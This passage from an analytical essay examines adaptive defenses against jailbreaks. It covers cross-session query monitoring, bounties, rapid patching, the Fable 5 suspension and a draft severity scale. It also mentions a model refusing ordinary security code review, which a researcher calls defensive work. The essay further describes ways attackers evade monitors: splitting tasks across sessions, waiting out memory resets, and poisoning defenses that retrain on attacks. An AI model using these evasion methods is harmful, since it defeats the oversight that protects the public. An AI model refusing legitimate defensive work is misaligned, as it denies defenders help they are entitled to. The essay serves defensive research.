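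The argument is strongest when the harmful queries are recognizable. A reviewer who sees one harmless-looking part of a divided task has no reason to ban anyone, so the 5% has to include the chance that the reviewer understands the query's purpose. That probably requires the kind of monitor described above, which collects related queries before review.

Monitoring queries together also depends on misuse taking many of them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that one to 30 very good answers from a model might help a great deal, though they doubt it. A commenter objected that this will become more likely as models surpass human experts. Agents also complicate counting queries, because one instruction can start a long piece of work, but their actions give a monitor more to examine.

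This approach has worked after the fact in at least one real case. In 2025, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the operation into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts involved.

### Accounts, privacy and legitimate experts

Companies can make extra accounts harder to get. Brown and Sabbaghi's team suggests stronger identity or payment checks, and Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method or device. Clustering by content helps even when these checks fail. None of these measures shows a company what someone asks another company's model, or an open-weight model on their own computer. In the 2025 benchmark, a weak open-weight model divided the task and combined the answers, so the provider of the strong model never saw the overall goal. Companies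 could share their records, but that would make the privacy problem worse.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Inter-query defenses are more intrusive than most because they need a history of queries. Greenblatt and Shlegeris concede that privacy concerns might keep their plan off a company's main service. They would remove some personal details before review, but they think companies should generally tell users not to expect privacy when using powerful models.

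Storing less is a partial solution. Chen, Carlini and Wagner kept summaries instead of images partly for this reason, and Magnet could keep its list of components without the conversations. But a list of dangerous things that someone has supposedly learned to make is still very sensitive, especially if it is wrong.

Deleting records sooner protects privacy but helps patient attackers. Blacklight's developers planned to empty its memory once a day, and estimated that someone who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. Daily resets work there because attacks on image classifiers need many similar queries. A person who needs only a hundred answers could spread the queries over a few months, so a monitor would have to keep records for at least that long.

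Legitimate experts may be the hardest problem, since they ask many of the same questions as misusers. In the illustration above, a toxicologist whose queries have a 2% chance of being flagged would face investigation 57% of the time. Magnet ignores the reasons users give because anyone can claim to be a student, so even an honest explanation doesn't help. Isak and Dressman would track intent separately and let each organization decide how much weight to give it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would consider a customer's background and stated purpose, then have a human expert review the suspicious queries. This would probably prevent many wrongful bans, but it would require collecting more personal information and having strangers read the expert's work.

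## Is the direction tractable and worthwhile?

Adaptive defenses are worth researching only if some attacks will get past any fixed defense. Otherwise, companies could build a good one and leave it alone. Companies must also be able to learn of those attacks and patch them before anyone does serious harm, without burdening ordinary users too much. And since Anthropic addressed its recommendations to other researchers, people who can't see a company's traffic must be able to contribute. There is strong evidence that fixed defenses fail, but it is much less clear that companies learn of attacks in time to prevent serious harm.

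### The record of fixed defenses

Fixed defenses have a poor record, though nobody has proved that they must fail. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke one leading defense for language models within hours of its release. They also cite the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who saw only "limited progress" in making image classifiers robust after a decade of work and thousands of papers.

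Red teaming of Anthropic's classifiers showed that newer defenses are much harder to break, but specialists still break them. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. When the institute tested Claude Fable 5, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This jailbreak was probably not universal, since Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one for that model.

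Carlini's pessimism should apply to adaptive defenses too, since attackers also beat the image defenses that monitored series of queries. But rapid response can fail repeatedly and still be useful, as long as it recovers quickly.

### Learning about a jailbreak

Anthropic planned this kind of defense before asking others to study it. In October 2024, it published a plan to detect jailbreaks after the fact and quickly retrain its classifiers on them. If a patch wasn't ready, the company would change the model's prompting in the meantime to reinforce its safety rules.

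In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three ways the company learns about jailbreaks that get past them. It pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. It checks conversations afterward with slower, more accurate classifiers, which can reveal a jailbreak but can't stop the answer. It also works with firms that watch public forums and black markets.

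Someone who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody won't be detected through the bounty program or forum monitoring, so only the later check of conversations could catch them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that this kind of attacker is unlikely, because they would have to find the jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks publicly. The top bounty was $26,000, or $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. Buying a secret jailbreak would also be difficult, because it would stay secret only if none of the seller's other customers reported it for the bounty.

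This argument assumes that the bounty hunters will find the same jailbreak as an attacker, or one so similar that a single patch stops both. If there are many different ways past the classifiers, the bounty hunters can report several and still miss the one the attacker uses. Peng and colleagues similarly say that monitoring helps most if the majority of people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use the same sort of strategies as those who do.

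Anthropic planned to test its monitoring by measuring how many of the bounty hunters' successful attacks it detected. That is a sensible check, since the company knows who the attackers are. But bounty hunters have little reason to hide from the monitoring, so the test would probably overestimate how well it detects careful criminals.

The same problem affects any search of past conversations. SecurityWeek reported that, after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can recognize such content.

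### Patching before serious harm

How quickly a company must patch a jailbreak depends on how much an attacker can do before the patch. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response may not be enough on its own if a single malicious answer can directly cause substantial harm. It is more promising when an attacker must use a jailbroken model repeatedly over a long period. It also helps if people first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, because the company may be able to patch it before anyone uses it for something worse. The company needs efficient ways to test and deploy updates, and a method that still works when real attackers change their approach.

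Anthropic relies on the same reasoning in its argument for its ASL-3 protections. It expects an amateur trying to make a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. When it discovers a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen the classifiers within "days to weeks". It cites work by Peng and colleagues, including jailbreak proliferation, as an important reason to think this is feasible. More sophisticated attacks might require a redesign that takes months.

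The company also tried proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from the red teaming of its first Constitutional Classifiers. It retrained a classifier on variants of the earlier prompts and tested it on the later ones, and the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because the attacks came from people trying to win a bounty. But those people were not attacking the retrained classifier, so the test doesn't show how well it works once attackers respond to it.

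Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deployment could add days. Faster training would therefore save little time. Research is more likely to help by finding jailbreaks sooner or by making patches trustworthy enough to deploy without a long review.

Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for one day in five to ten, or less. If the company takes *D* days to discover and patch a jailbreak, and attackers then take *T* days to publish another, the model is exposed for *D*/(*D* + *T*) of the time. When *D* is 5, *T* has to be at least 45 to limit exposure to one day in ten. If *T* is also 5, the model is exposed half the time. Rapid response is therefore a poor substitute for a strong static defense, because a quick patch helps little if the next jailbreak is easy to find.

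Even one day of access in ten may be too much. Over three months, that is about nine days, enough for dozens of queries if someone can save them up. The interruptions are a bigger obstacle if each question depends on what went wrong in the laboratory that week. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might quickly get a detailed plan and carry it out without further help, and that its protection is weaker when a little guidance is enough.

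Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic expects them to keep meeting its own standard for the industry, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic says it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, whose classifiers Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless.

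Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop every leading company from releasing new models.

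Anthropic then worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. When its classifiers block a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic patched a known jailbreak within about three weeks, but this was an easy test of rapid response. Other people had found the jailbreak, so Anthropic didn't have to detect it. Fable 5 was offline for most of that time, so attackers couldn't exploit the delay. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of it. Anthropic doesn't say how it produced the training data, so we don't know whether it used jailbreak proliferation.

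The jailbreak also probably didn't need an urgent patch. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. CyberScoop reported that she and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls.

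Moussouris warned that nobody could meaningfully fix this behavior, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, but she was right that the model would become worse for defenders. The company says its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris replied in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders do this work every day, and that most of the organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5.

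### Deciding which jailbreaks are urgent

Part of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and companies and governments had no agreed way to decide. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

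| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

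The sum gives a minimum level. Anthropic could raise that level, for example if a patch would take a long time, but couldn't lower it. The company says it would start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when nothing else could find it. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

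By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored zero as well. That seems reasonable if the account is accurate, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it argued that the jailbreak was minor. CNAS proposes fairly similar criteria but would have the US government assess each case, through the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

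A credible scale of jailbreak severity would let adaptive defenses block less legitimate work, because a company that can show that a jailbreak is harmless doesn't have to tighten its defenses to stop it.

### The cost of repeated patching

False positives are a particular problem for rapid response because every patch can add more. In Anthropic's test on the red-teaming prompts, the retrained classifier flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought adding harmless biology examples to the training data would probably help. But a few uncorrected increases of that size would make the model much less useful to biologists.

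Defenses that adapt after attacks also create a security risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can corrupt a defense that learns from their inputs. They note that OpenAI has proposed similar methods using AI agents, so the problem may not be limited to Anthropic. Checking the training data more carefully would probably reduce the risk but slow the response.

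Monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this hurts its relations with them. Thirty days should be enough to study a newly reported attack, but not to catch an attacker who works over a longer period.

Large companies can probably afford the staff. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It is also creating a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. A smaller developer might struggle to do either.

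### Models that nobody can patch

A company can patch a model only while it controls the copies people use. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version and remove its safeguards. While Fable 5 was offline, Moussouris predicted in her first Luta Security article that many open-weight and foreign models would match it within months.

If she is right, patching a closed model may keep a dangerous capability away from attackers for only a few months. She also argues that strict safeguards mostly slow down defenders, since attackers can use other models. This objection is strong when other models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic found in the Amazon case, but weaker for a capability that only the newest closed models have.

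The value of a few months also depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good model, provided the safeguards don't block defensive work. Preparing for a biological attack usually takes much longer, so a short delay helps less. A short lead makes it more important to fix jailbreaks quickly. If open-weight models were three months behind, for example, a jailbreak that worked for two weeks would waste about 15% of the time in which the safeguards could have made a difference.

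### What outside researchers can add

Detection in real traffic is hard for outsiders to study. They can't see how many jailbreaks a company misses, or how long people use one before the company notices. They also have limited information about the threats companies are preparing for. Anthropic, for example, keeps the details of its threat models internal and published its safeguards report with redactions.

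Researchers outside Anthropic can still develop and test methods. Peng began the original rapid response project in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and the team made its benchmark public. Huang and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, found a weakness in the method after Anthropic had adopted it. Outsiders also find jailbreaks, although Anthropic wants to rely on them less. Once AI can largely automate research, it wants its internal red team to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programs combined.

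How attackers respond to a patch may be the best question for outsiders to study, because it doesn't require a company's traffic. Researchers could let people attack an open-weight model behind a safeguard, update the safeguard after each successful attack, and measure how long the next one takes. Tensor Trust attracted hundreds of thousands of attacks with a game, so finding enough participants should be possible.
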